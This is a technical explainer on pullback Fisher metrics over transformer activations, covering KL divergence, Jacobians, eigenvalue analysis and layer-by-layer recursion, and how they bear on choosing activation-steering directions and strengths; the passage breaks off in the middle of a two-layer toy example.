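# Riemannian geometry of neural network activations: measuring sensitivity and choosing where and how to steer

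## Networks, output distributions and the idea of a metric

The Riemannian geometry of neural network activations is a way to measure how much a change inside a network affects its output. As a network processes an input, it produces lists of numbers called activations at every stage, and researchers can alter these numbers during the run. Alterations of the same size can have very different effects, from leaving the output almost untouched to changing it completely. Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of lengths on curved spaces, makes it possible to define the length of a small alteration as the distance it moves the output. The main application so far is activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Most of the work applying this geometry to language models dates from 2026 and consists of preprints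 and conference papers.

### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a stack of layers to estimate, at each position, which token comes next. At a given layer and token position, the network produces a vector of *d* numbers, called the activation *h*. In GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, *d* is 768; in Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, it is 4,096.

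Each layer computes an output, partly from the activations at earlier positions, and adds it to the activation it received. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add, a change to the stream at layer 8 stays in the sum, but every later layer also computes its output from the changed stream, which makes the final effect hard to predict.

The last activation is the final representation, λ. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product $w_i \cdot \lambda$ is that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

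$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i\cdot\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot\lambda}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

Write *f* for everything the remaining layers do to *h*, so that λ = *f*(*h*). This is a long non-linear computation, and nobody can read off its formula what a change in *h* will do. For a small change δ*h*, calculus gives a stand-in:

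$$f(h+\delta h) \approx f(h) + J\,\delta h$$

The matrix *J* is the Jacobian. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*-th number of λ changes as the *j*-th number of *h* changes. It gives the best linear approximation near *h*, because the error shrinks faster than the step. *J* depends on *h*, so it differs between prompts and also changes after a large push on the same prompt.

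### How far apart two predictions are

A change in λ is still an internal matter. What a reader of the model's output meets is a probability distribution, so the useful measure is one between distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no", each with probability 0.5, and an intervention raises "yes" to 0.6. The KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. If the intervention instead raises "yes" from 0.89 to 0.99, the shift is still ten percentage points, but the divergence is about 0.169, roughly eight times as large, because the probability of "no" has fallen from 0.11 to 0.01.

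KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. Going back from 0.99 to 0.89 gives about 0.081. The asymmetry fades for smaller changes, which makes it possible to build a metric from KL divergence. For example, the step between 0.5 and 0.6 gives 0.0204 in one direction and 0.0201 in the other.

### A ruler that changes with place and direction

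A Riemannian metric assigns a symmetric positive-definite matrix *M* to every point of a space, and *M* varies smoothly from point to point (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017, *Latent Space Oddity*). The squared length of a small step δ from a point is δᵀ*M*δ, where *M* is the matrix at that point. In the flat metric, *M* is the identity matrix everywhere, so the formula reduces to Pythagoras's theorem and a step of a given size has the same length in every direction.

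A map projection shows why anyone would want something else. Take the plainest one, which plots longitude across the page and latitude up it, with equal spacing for every degree. One degree north is about 111 km of ground anywhere. One degree east is 111 km at the equator, about 56 km at 60° north, and nothing at all at the pole. An honest ruler for this page has to change with latitude and also with the direction of the step. For a step of *a* degrees east and *b* degrees north at latitude φ, the squared length on the ground in kilometres is

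$$111^2\left(a^2\cos^2\varphi + b^2\right)$$

This formula is a pullback, which gives a step on the page the length of the corresponding step on the ground. Pehle and Slotine (2026), in *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems*, state the general definition, in which the inner product of two steps is the inner product of their images under the map. If *J* is the Jacobian of the map and *M* is the metric on the space it maps to, the pulled-back metric is *J*ᵀ*MJ*. For the page, *J* has 111 cos φ and 111 on its diagonal, the ground's metric is flat, and the product is the formula above. In a network, the activation *h* takes the place of the page and the output distribution takes the place of the ground. If a matrix *H* measures small changes in the distribution, the result is the pullback Fisher metric, *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ*.

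At the pole, a step east has zero length, so the matrix is no longer positive-definite and the recipe does not yield a Riemannian metric in the strict sense. In general, the pullback degenerates wherever the Jacobian sends some non-zero step to zero, which always happens when the map goes from more dimensions to fewer (*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, 2022). *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, on constrained prompts, the part of a language model's residual stream that the unembedding can read has fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. This result counts directions at the readout and does not measure how an earlier layer responds to a push, but it suggests that language models normally have a great many directions that are like east at the pole, or close to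 it.

The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and a geodesic is a path of least length. On a flat map, two towns at 60° north on opposite sides of the globe lie on a horizontal line. Following that line means travelling about 10,000 km, while the route over the pole is about 6,700 km. The straight line on the map is the longer route because the map distorts distances on the curved globe. A straight line through activation space can also be longer than another path between the same two points.

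### Steps and gradients are different things

Besides defining lengths, a metric turns a gradient into a direction of travel, and much of the argument about steering depends on this. A vector here is a step of so many degrees east and so many north. A covector is a rule that takes a step and returns a number. The gradient of air temperature on the map is a covector. At some place on the 60th parallel, it might be one degree Celsius warmer per degree east and one per degree north. Applying it to any small step gives the change in temperature, without needing a metric.

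The temperature climbs fastest in a direction more east than north, even though its gradient is (1, 1). A degree east is only half as long on the ground as a degree north at this latitude, so the temperature rises twice as fast per kilometre going east. Up to a constant, the metric matrix $M$ here has 1/4 and 1 on its diagonal. Applying its inverse to the gradient gives the steepest direction, (4, 1), which is four degrees east for every degree north. Amari states the general rule as a lemma in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*. The direction in which a function climbs fastest for a given length of step is $M^{-1}$ times its gradient, and this reduces to the gradient only when the space is Euclidean and its axes are orthonormal.

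The same problem arises if the mapmaker switches longitude from degrees to minutes of arc. The eastward number in every step grows by a factor of 60, while the eastward number in every gradient shrinks by the same factor. The result of adding the gradient to the position therefore depends on the units, unless the gradient is first multiplied by the inverse metric.

Suppose a researcher reads a concept, such as past tense, off the final representation λ with weights β, so that the score is β·λ. The gradient of that score with respect to an earlier layer's activation *h* is the covector *q* = *J*ᵀβ, and *q*·δ*h* predicts how much a small step δ*h* will raise the score. To steer, the researcher has to add a step, which is a vector, to *h*. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *FishBack* that converting *q* into a step requires a metric, and that adding a multiple of *q* directly means choosing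 the flat metric, intentionally or not.

### Activation steering in its common form

The most common steering rule is a single line:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here *v* is the same vector for every prompt, and α sets the strength. Methods differ mainly in how they obtain *v*. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses the difference between the mean activation on examples of a behaviour and the mean on examples of its opposite. Activation addition (ActAdd) uses the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts. Inference-time intervention (ITI) works on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, and finds its directions with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. People have used such vectors to make models more truthful, change the sentiment of their text and switch refusals on or off.

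The covector problem arises for the weights of a probe, which are a covector, but not for a difference between two mean activations, which is already a step. All of these methods, however, treat a push of size α as equally strong at every point and in every direction.

In practice such pushes are unreliable. Wang and colleagues collect reports of vectors that work at one layer and fail at another, narrow ranges of usable strength, and effects that vary from input to input and sometimes reverse sign. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also report less fluent and less varied text. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examines how models respond to questions about entities that do not exist. The strength that worked there was 15 for a Gemma model, 5 for a Qwen model and 1 in absolute value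 for a Llama model. A larger Gemma model, with nine billion parameters, damped the same intervention so much that its results were not comparable.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trains single steering vectors to reproduce the gains in ability that a model had made through reinforcement learning. One vector recovers most of the gain at lower and intermediate layers but less near the output, even though the vectors there shift the mean activation at the following layer by a larger relative amount. Many researchers choose a middle layer by convention. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), for example, intervenes by default about 45 per cent of the way up the stack.

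Wang and colleagues attribute all of these problems to the flat metric. This is a hypothesis, and some of the problems could have simpler explanations. If one model's activations are larger than another's, the value of α that works will differ between them under any geometry. A flat metric scaled appropriately for each model and layer would correct for that. The case for a full metric rests on differences between directions, which a single scale factor can't correct.

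### Where the ideas come from

In *Information and the Accuracy Attainable in the Estimation of Statistical Parameters* (1945, reprinted 1992), Rao treated a family of probability distributions as a space in which each distribution is a point. He defined the squared length of the step between two neighbouring points as the average square of the relative change in the probability of each observation. The matrix that determines this length is the information matrix that the statistician R. A. Fisher had introduced in the 1920s. Rao proposed measuring the distance between two populations along a geodesic. For the yes/no example, where θ is the probability of "yes", his formula gives a squared length of (dθ)²/(θ(1−θ)). At θ = 0.5, a step of 0.1 has squared length 0.04, and half of that, 0.02, is almost exactly the KL divergence computed earlier. For small steps in general, the KL divergence is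 approximately half the squared length.

Amari brought the metric to neural networks in the 1990s to train them. Each point in his space is a setting of the network's weights. His *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998) is the standard reference for the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information. In the map example, the ordinary gradient corresponds to (1, 1) and the natural gradient to (4, 1). *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) later defined a metric on the weights by working backwards through the network from a metric on its outputs.

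*Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks* (Hauser and Ray, 2017) moved the metric from weights to activations. It puts a metric on the space of activations at each layer by carrying the output metric back towards the input through the Jacobians. In its figures, circles at the last layer become stretched and tilted shapes at earlier ones. The experiments were small, using two-dimensional networks trained to separate a pair of spirals. The output metric was flat, so lengths did not yet measure changes in the output probabilities.

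In the same year, *Latent Space Oddity* applied the pullback to variational autoencoders, generative models that turn a short code into an image or other data. Two codes separated by a short straight line can produce very different images, so Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg measured the distance between codes by the distance between their outputs. They tested this by clustering the codes of handwritten digits. Replacing straight-line distance with pulled-back distance raised the clustering score from about 78 to 94 per cent for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65 to 81 per cent for 5, 6 and 9. This is decent evidence that straight-line distances between codes are misleading, at least in small image models, but the experiment did not test any interventions.

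Their version depended on a Gaussian output. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) removed that restriction by pulling back Rao's metric instead of the flat one, so the approach covers any model whose output is a distribution with a differentiable KL divergence. One of its examples is the categorical distribution, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of outcomes, as a language model does when predicting the next token.

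Work on language-model activations followed in 2026. In February, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park and colleagues, 2026) used the geometry to probe and steer the final representation, and left the intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, to future research. *FishBack* addressed those layers in May with the metric *G*, which Wang and colleagues derive from the model's computation without fitting to data. The same month, Wurgaft and colleagues instead fitted curved surfaces to recorded activations and to recorded outputs, and compared paths along the two. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) models activations as points on a sphere and measures distance by angle, because the lengths of activations at a given layer cluster tightly around one value. All four count as Riemannian or information-geometric steering, but distance on a sphere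 or on a fitted surface of activations need not match the distance by which the output moves.

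## Deriving how far a small activation change moves the output

A researcher must choose which output to measure and how to measure the distance between two outputs before deriving the pullback Fisher metric *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ*. The choice of output can change the metric a great deal, but the choice of distance hardly matters for small steps.

### Which output to watch

Wang and colleagues use the next-token probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Wurgaft and colleagues ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, keep the probabilities of the seven weekday tokens, and pool the rest of the vocabulary into an eighth category, "other". In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of output but learn an approximation to the metric from data. Under a pooled output, a step that only moves probability between non-weekday tokens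 has zero length. No step is longer than it is under the full vocabulary, because merging outcomes can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions.

Another option is to delete the tokens of the target concept and renormalise the rest. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the off-target divergence, which Wang and colleagues use to score their interventions. But they derive *G* from the full vocabulary, so *G* also penalises the intended change in the concept.

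The output can also cover a whole continuation. The KL divergence between two distributions over continuations is a sum over positions, in which each term is the average divergence at that position given the text so far. The metric is therefore a sum as well:

$$G_{\text{seq}} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[J_t^\top H_t J_t\right]$$

Here $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the final representation at position *t* with respect to the altered activation, and the average is over texts sampled from the unaltered model. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* evaluates some of its interventions on continuations by feeding the model the same fixed text with and without the intervention and comparing the predictions. The derivation below uses the full vocabulary at a single position, and the same algebra applies to each term of the sum.

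### Three distances that agree for small changes

Suppose each probability $p_i$ changes by a small amount $dp_i$. Rao's squared length, also called the squared Fisher length, is the sum of $(dp_i)^2/p_i$. The KL divergence is the sum of $-p_i\ln(1+dp_i/p_i)$. When we expand the logarithm, the first-order terms sum to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The second-order term is half the squared Fisher length.

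Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$d_H(p,p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{p'}\rVert$$

Taking square roots places every distribution on a sphere of radius one, where ordinary curve-fitting tools work. Since $\sqrt{p_i}$ changes by about $dp_i/(2\sqrt{p_i})$, the squared Hellinger distance is about one eighth of the squared Fisher length. For small changes, then,

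$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac12\sum_i\frac{(dp_i)^2}{p_i} \approx 4\,d_H^2$$

Defining the Hellinger distance without the factor 1/√2 changes the 4 to 2. When the probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the earlier two-token example, the three expressions give 0.0204, 0.0200 and 0.0203. When it rises from 0.89 to 0.99, they give 0.169, 0.051 and 0.113, so they agree only locally. For the same output, a pulled-back Hellinger metric is *G*/8, which has the same eigenvectors and geodesics as *G*.

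One reason to prefer this family of distances over, say, the plain squared change in probability is that they don't change when irrelevant randomness is added to the output. Suppose someone flips a fair coin every time the model outputs "yes" and records "yes, heads" or "yes, tails". The coin carries no information about the model, so it shouldn't affect the distance between two versions of the model. The Fisher length stays the same, because each half contributes (*dp*/2)²/(*p*/2) and the two add up to (*dp*)²/*p*. But the coin halves the contribution of "yes" to the plain squared change. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that the Fisher metric is the only one, up to a constant factor, that stays the same under all changes that preserve statistical information.

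For larger changes, the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters in practice. The divergence from "before" to "after" becomes very large when an intervention makes a likely token very unlikely, while the reverse divergence becomes very large when it makes a very unlikely token likely. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* reports that the two orders lead to different behaviour when moving between distributions that are far apart. This derivation uses the order from "before" to "after".

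### From the final representation to the output

The softmax formula becomes easier to differentiate after moving its denominator into the exponent:

$$p_i = e^{w_i\cdot\lambda - A(\lambda)}, \qquad A(\lambda)=\ln\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot\lambda}$$

A set of distributions with this form is an exponential family, and *A* is its log-normaliser. The gradient of *A* is the average unembedding row, $\bar w = \sum_i p_i w_i$.

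A step Δλ changes the score of token *i* by $w_i\cdot\Delta\lambda$. The log-ratio of its old probability to its new one is therefore $A(\lambda+\Delta\lambda) - A(\lambda) - w_i\cdot\Delta\lambda$. Averaging over tokens with the old probabilities gives the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = A(\lambda+\Delta\lambda)-A(\lambda)-\bar w\cdot\Delta\lambda$$

This equation is exact for a step of any size. Geometrically, it is the height of the surface *A* above the plane that touches it at λ, a quantity known as a Bregman divergence. Close to the point of contact, the height depends on the second derivatives of *A*. Each $p_i$ changes with λ at the rate $p_i(w_i-\bar w)$, so differentiating $\bar w$ gives

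$$H = \sum_i p_i\,(w_i-\bar w)(w_i-\bar w)^\top, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac12\,\Delta\lambda^\top H\,\Delta\lambda$$

*H* is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) write it as $W_U^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W_U$ in *Jacobian Scopes*. *H* is also Rao's information matrix with λ as the parameter, because $(w_i-\bar w)\cdot\Delta\lambda$ is the relative change in $p_i$, and $\Delta\lambda^\top H\Delta\lambda$ is the average of its square.

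Δλᵀ*H*Δλ is the variance of the score changes across tokens. A step changes the output little if it raises the scores of all plausible tokens by about the same amount, or if it mostly affects tokens with negligible probability. It changes the output much more if it separates the scores of tokens to which the model assigns about equal probability. When the model assigns almost all the probability to one token, *H* is close to zero in every direction, so the same step changes the output much less than on a prompt with several plausible next tokens.

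### From an earlier layer to the final representation

Now let the change happen at an earlier layer. A small step δ*h* changes the final representation by *J*δ*h*, plus an error of order ‖δ*h*‖². Since the KL divergence is quadratic in Δλ, this error adds only terms of third order and above. Substituting Δλ = *J*δ*h* gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac12\,(J\,\delta h)^\top H\,(J\,\delta h)=\frac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h,\qquad G=J^\top HJ$$

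For this to work, λ has to be the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies, so *J* includes the model's final normalisation step as well as its remaining layers.

The second-order formula needs only first derivatives of the network, even though the network is strongly non-linear. The KL divergence is zero at zero step and never negative, so its gradient there is zero. The network's second derivatives appear in the second derivative of the KL divergence only multiplied by that gradient, so they drop out. The pullback is therefore the exact matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at zero step. Liu and colleagues make the same argument for changes to the embedding of one input token at a time, which they use to find which words in a prompt a prediction depends on. Because the gradient is zero, a first-order measure of the change in the distribution would give zero for every word.

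### The same matrix in optimisation

People who train networks already know *G* by another name. If the correct next token is *y*, the training loss is −ln $p_y$, which equals $A(\lambda)-w_y\cdot\lambda$. The second term is linear, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to λ is *H* for every possible *y*. With respect to the earlier activation *h*, it is

$$\nabla_h^2 L_y = J^\top HJ+\sum_k\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\lambda_k}\,\nabla_h^2 f_k$$

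where $f_k$ is the *k*-th component of the map from *h* to λ. The sum contains the curvature of the network, which is costly to compute and can make the matrix have negative eigenvalues. Dropping it leaves the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, and Wang and colleagues prove that *G* is this matrix for the activation.

Dropping the sum is exact for the KL divergence but an approximation for the loss on a particular label. The KL divergence is the average increase in the loss when *y* is drawn from the model's prediction before the step. The gradient of the loss with respect to λ is $\bar w - w_y$, which averages to zero over such tokens, so the sum vanishes. Algorithms that multiply a vector by the Gauss–Newton matrix without forming the matrix therefore also work for steering, with activations in place of weights.

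### A model with three tokens

A toy model makes the formulas easy to check. Take three tokens with unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and a final representation λ = (0, 0). All scores are zero, each token has probability 1/3, and the average row is (1/3, 1/3). The covariance is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2/9&-1/9\\-1/9&2/9\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1/3, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1/9. A step along (1, −1) makes the first token more likely relative to the second, while a step along (1, 1) makes both more likely relative to the third. For steps of the same length, the estimated KL divergence along (1, 1) is a third of that along (1, −1). The table compares the exact KL divergence, calculated from *A*, with this second-order estimate.

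| Step Δλ | Exact KL | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.00333 | 0.00333 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.00110 | 0.00111 |
| (3, −3) | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| (3, 3) | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| (−3, −3) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the small steps, the estimate is within about one per cent of the exact output change, but for (3, 3) it is more than 60 per cent too high. A quadratic formula gives the same value for a step and its reverse, but the exact changes for (3, 3) and (−3, −3) differ because (3, 3) nearly eliminates one token and (−3, −3) nearly eliminates two. The close match at (−3, −3) is a coincidence, since the estimate is less accurate at the smaller step (−1, −1), where the exact change is 0.119 and the estimate is 0.111.

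The metric also changes along the step. At λ = (3, 3), the third token's probability has fallen to 0.024 and the eigenvalue for (1, 1) has dropped from 0.111 to about 0.012. Another step in the same direction would change the output distribution very little, and the matrix calculated at the origin overstates that change. For steps in λ, the exact KL divergence eventually grows at most linearly with the step's length, while the estimate keeps growing with the square of the length. This limit doesn't hold in general for steps in *h*, because the layers in between can amplify or damp a large change.

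### Eigenvalues and random steps

The eigenvectors of *G* are perpendicular directions in activation space. A step of length *r* along an eigenvector with eigenvalue γ moves the output by about ½γ*r*², so a step of fixed length moves the output most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

A step of length *r* in a random direction spreads evenly over the eigenvectors. On average, it puts a share 1/*d* of its squared length on each, where *d* is the number of dimensions, so the expected cost is

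$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]\approx\frac{r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(G)}{2d}$$

The trace tr(*G*) is the sum of the eigenvalues. If the toy model's λ is itself the steered activation, *J* is the identity and *G* = *H*, so the trace is 4/9. The average output change is then *r*²/9, halfway between the changes along the two eigenvectors, *r*²/6 and *r*²/18. Liu and colleagues interpret their scores using the trace, because a random nudge to a word's embedding changes the prediction in proportion to the trace of that word's pulled-back metric. Their scoring method keeps only the contribution of the leading eigenvector of *H*.

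A random step can greatly understate the worst case. As measured by *G*, the output change along the leading eigenvector is *d*γ/tr(*G*) times the average for a random step of the same size, where *d* is the number of activation dimensions and γ is the largest eigenvalue. If a single direction held all of the trace in an activation with 4,096 dimensions, the ratio would be 4,096. Evidence that random noise of a certain size barely affects a model's output therefore does not show that a targeted step of the same size is safe.

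### Directions that cost nothing

*G* has no negative eigenvalues, but some are often zero, as with the map's metric at the pole, so strictly speaking it is a pseudo-metric. *The Geometric Wall* bounds its rank, the number of non-zero eigenvalues, by the rank of *J* and by the number of tokens minus one. A full vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the second bound is larger than the 4,096 eigenvalues and doesn't force any of them to be zero. The usual problem there is eigenvalues that are tiny but not exactly zero. Pooling the output into seven weekdays and "other" guarantees exact zeros, because eight probabilities that sum to one allow at most seven non-zero eigenvalues.

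With only two outcomes there is at most one. *Concept frustration* (2026) proves, for a network with one hidden layer and a yes/no output, that the metric on activations is

$$p(1-p)\,g\,g^\top$$

where *p* is the probability of "yes" and *g* is the gradient of its log-odds. The same algebra holds for any differentiable log-odds. Every direction perpendicular to *g* is free.

In the toy model, sensitivity depends heavily on which output we measure. If we pool the first two tokens and record only whether the model picks the third, the probability of the third token is 1/3 and the gradient of its log-odds is (−1/2, −1/2), so the formula gives a matrix with 1/18 in every entry. Its eigenvalue for (1, 1) is still 1/9, but the eigenvalue for (1, −1) falls from 1/3 to zero. A small step along (1, −1), the direction that moves the full output most, therefore leaves the pooled output unchanged to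 first order.

For a step along a zero-eigenvalue direction, the KL divergence is zero only to second order. Under the pooled output, a step of (3, −3) still lowers the probability of the third token from 0.33 to 0.05, with a KL divergence of about 0.41. Wang and colleagues therefore choose the shortest step among those with equal second-order KL divergence, so that it has no component along the zero-eigenvalue directions.

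A common remedy is to replace *G* with *G* + ε*I* for a small positive ε, which raises every eigenvalue by ε. Eigenvalues far above ε barely change, those that were zero become ε, and the matrix becomes invertible. In the pooled toy model with ε = 0.01, the eigenvalues become 0.121 and 0.01. Oozeer and colleagues argue that the added term is a structural part of the metric and not merely a numerical convenience. This is clearly right for steering, because the steering direction depends on the inverse, which is largest where the eigenvalues are smallest. The value of ε limits how far a step can go in directions where *G* has eigenvalues near zero. As ε grows, the direction (*G* + ε*I*)⁻¹*q* turns towards *q*, the direction a flat metric would give.

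### What depends on the coordinates

Suppose we double every number in *h* and halve the weights that multiply it. The model's predictions stay the same, but a step in the new activation must be twice as long to produce the same change in the output. Every eigenvalue of *G* therefore falls to a quarter of its previous value, and so does the trace. If the trace is four times as large at layer 3 as at layer 9, the reason may be that the activations at layer 3 are half as long.

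Stretching a single axis changes more than the scale. Take the toy model again with *G* = *H*, and double only the first coordinate. The metric becomes

$$\tilde G=\begin{pmatrix}1/18&-1/18\\-1/18&4/18\end{pmatrix}$$

The trace falls from 8/18 to 5/18, the condition number rises from 3 to about 6.2, and the eigenvectors point in different directions. Rank is one of the few spectral properties that such a change preserves.

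The quantity *q*ᵀ*G*⁻¹*q* also stays the same when the coordinates are stretched. For a concept read from the first coordinate of λ, *q* is (1, 0) and *q*ᵀ*G*⁻¹*q* is 6. In the stretched coordinates, *q* becomes (1/2, 0) because each unit of the new coordinate raises the score half as much, and the result is again 6. To second order, raising a concept score by ρ requires a KL divergence of at least ρ²/(2*q*ᵀ*G*⁻¹*q*), which is ρ²/12 here. This minimum change in the output therefore doesn't depend on the units a researcher uses for activations.

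*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* generalises the point to any invertible linear change of an activation's coordinates, with a compensating change downstream. A trained model comes with one particular set of coordinates, so its eigenvalues still measure how sensitive the output is to a step of unit length in those coordinates. They depend on the coordinates as well as on the model's behaviour.

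Adding ε*I* weakens this independence because *I* measures length in the current coordinates. Wang and colleagues set ε to the median positive eigenvalue of *G*, so that, unlike a fixed ε, it scales with *G* when all activations are multiplied by the same number. Their rule does not cover the stretching of a single axis. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* handles that case by replacing *I* with a reference matrix that transforms with the coordinates. The steering direction then agrees across coordinate systems to within 10⁻¹², whereas going back to the identity after each change of coordinates alters it substantially. Researchers still have to choose the reference matrix, and the output metric gives no basis for that choice in directions where the metric is zero.

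### What the metric leaves out

*G* is computed at one activation, so its estimate of the change in output can be inaccurate for large steps. Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the third-order error stays below a chosen fraction η of the estimate. The radius is η*m*/(2*C*), where *m* is the smallest eigenvalue in the subspace they use and *C* bounds the size of the third-order error, so a tiny *m* makes the radius tiny. In their tests on small synthetic models, typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius, but the median cosine similarity between the direction from *G* and the exact best direction was still at least 0.997. At least in models this simple, the direction can therefore remain useful for steps too long for the error guarantee to apply.

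The single-position metric also ignores effects on later tokens. Attention carries the altered activation's influence to later positions, so a step with no effect on the next word may still change a word three places later. The metric for whole continuations includes these effects, but only for the continuations it averages over. Many steering methods add the same vector at every position of the prompt. For these methods, *J* has to be the sum of the Jacobians from all the altered positions, because their effects on λ can reinforce or cancel each other.

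Finally, the KL divergence doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Consider the direction in which a step of a given size produces the largest KL divergence in the toy model. Moving in that direction hardly changes what a reader would understand if the first two tokens are "big" and "large", but it can reverse the answer if they are "yes" and "no". *H* is identical in both cases, and it is also the same whether the reversed answer is an improvement or a mistake.

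## Carrying the metric from layer to layer

The Jacobian *J* in *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ* is a product of matrices, one for each layer between the altered activation and the final representation. This gives a formula for the metric at one layer in terms of the metric at the next. The formula shows how ordinary layers can produce very large and very small eigenvalues, and it rules out one published explanation for the small ones.

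### The backward recursion

Write $h^{(\ell)}$ for the activation after ℓ layers, $F_\ell(h^{(\ell)})$ for the output that the next layer adds to it, and *L* for the number of layers. Then

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + F_\ell(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad A_\ell = I + B_\ell$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the whole layer. $B_\ell$ is the Jacobian of $F_\ell$ and describes how the layer's own output responds to a change in its input. The identity matrix comes from the skip connection, which carries the activation past the layer unchanged.

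A small step δ*h* at layer ℓ becomes the step $A_\ell\,\delta h$ one layer later. Both steps lead to the same change in the output, so they must have the same length under the metrics of their own layers:

$$\delta h^\top G^{(\ell)}\,\delta h = (A_\ell\,\delta h)^\top G^{(\ell+1)}(A_\ell\,\delta h)$$

This holds for every small step, and both metrics are symmetric matrices, so

$$G^{(\ell)} = A_\ell^\top\,G^{(\ell+1)}A_\ell$$

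Wang and colleagues derive the same recursion from the chain rule. It starts with the final normalisation, which turns $h^{(L)}$ into λ after the last layer. If $N$ is its Jacobian, then $G^{(L)} = N^\top HN$. Each earlier layer multiplies the result by one more $A$ on the right and its transpose on the left. The metric is therefore computed backwards through the network, in the same order as the gradients in training.

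How much a layer changes the metric depends on how strongly the layer's output varies with its input. If the output is constant, *B* = 0 and the metric is the same before and after the layer, however large the constant.

The recursion needs only *d* × *d* matrices when the altered activation is at the position whose next-token prediction we measure. Attention carries information only forwards, so a change at the last position stays in that position's stream. If the change is at an earlier position, *h* must stack the activations of all positions from the altered one onwards. The formula is the same, but with ten positions in GPT-2 Small, each *A* has 7,680 rows instead of 768.

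### How much one layer can worsen the conditioning

The condition number κ of a metric is the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. If κ is 100, a step along the most sensitive direction produces 100 times as much KL divergence as an equally long step along the least sensitive direction that still affects the output.

Suppose the norm of *B*, the largest factor by which *B* scales the length of any vector, is at most ρ, where ρ < 1. If *v* has length 1, then *Bv* has length at most ρ. Since *Av* = *v* + *Bv*, the length of *Av* is between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ.

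Now let $\gamma_{\max}$ and $\gamma_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $G^{(\ell+1)}$, both positive for the moment. The recursion gives

$$\gamma_{\min}(1-\rho)^2 \;\le\; v^\top G^{(\ell)}v \;\le\; \gamma_{\max}(1+\rho)^2$$

All eigenvalues of $G^{(\ell)}$ must lie between these limits, and dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives the bound:

$$\kappa(G^{(\ell)}) \le \left(\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^2\kappa(G^{(\ell+1)})$$

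The bound still holds if some eigenvalues of $G^{(\ell+1)}$ are zero. $A^\top GA$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $G^{1/2}AA^\top G^{1/2}$, which acts only within the directions where *G* is positive, and the same two limits apply there.

Repeating the argument layer by layer multiplies the factors. With ρ = 0.1, the bound allows a factor of about 1.5 per layer, or roughly 120 over twelve layers. With ρ = 0.5, it allows 9 per layer, or almost 300 billion over twelve. The factor goes to infinity as ρ approaches 1. The bound does not apply when ρ ≥ 1, because *B* could then cancel the skip connection in some direction, and *A* would send a non-zero step to zero.

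### Two layers in front of the three-token model

The three-token model from the derivation of *G* has a final representation of two numbers and the metric *H*, with condition number 3. Put two identical linear layers in front of it, each with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

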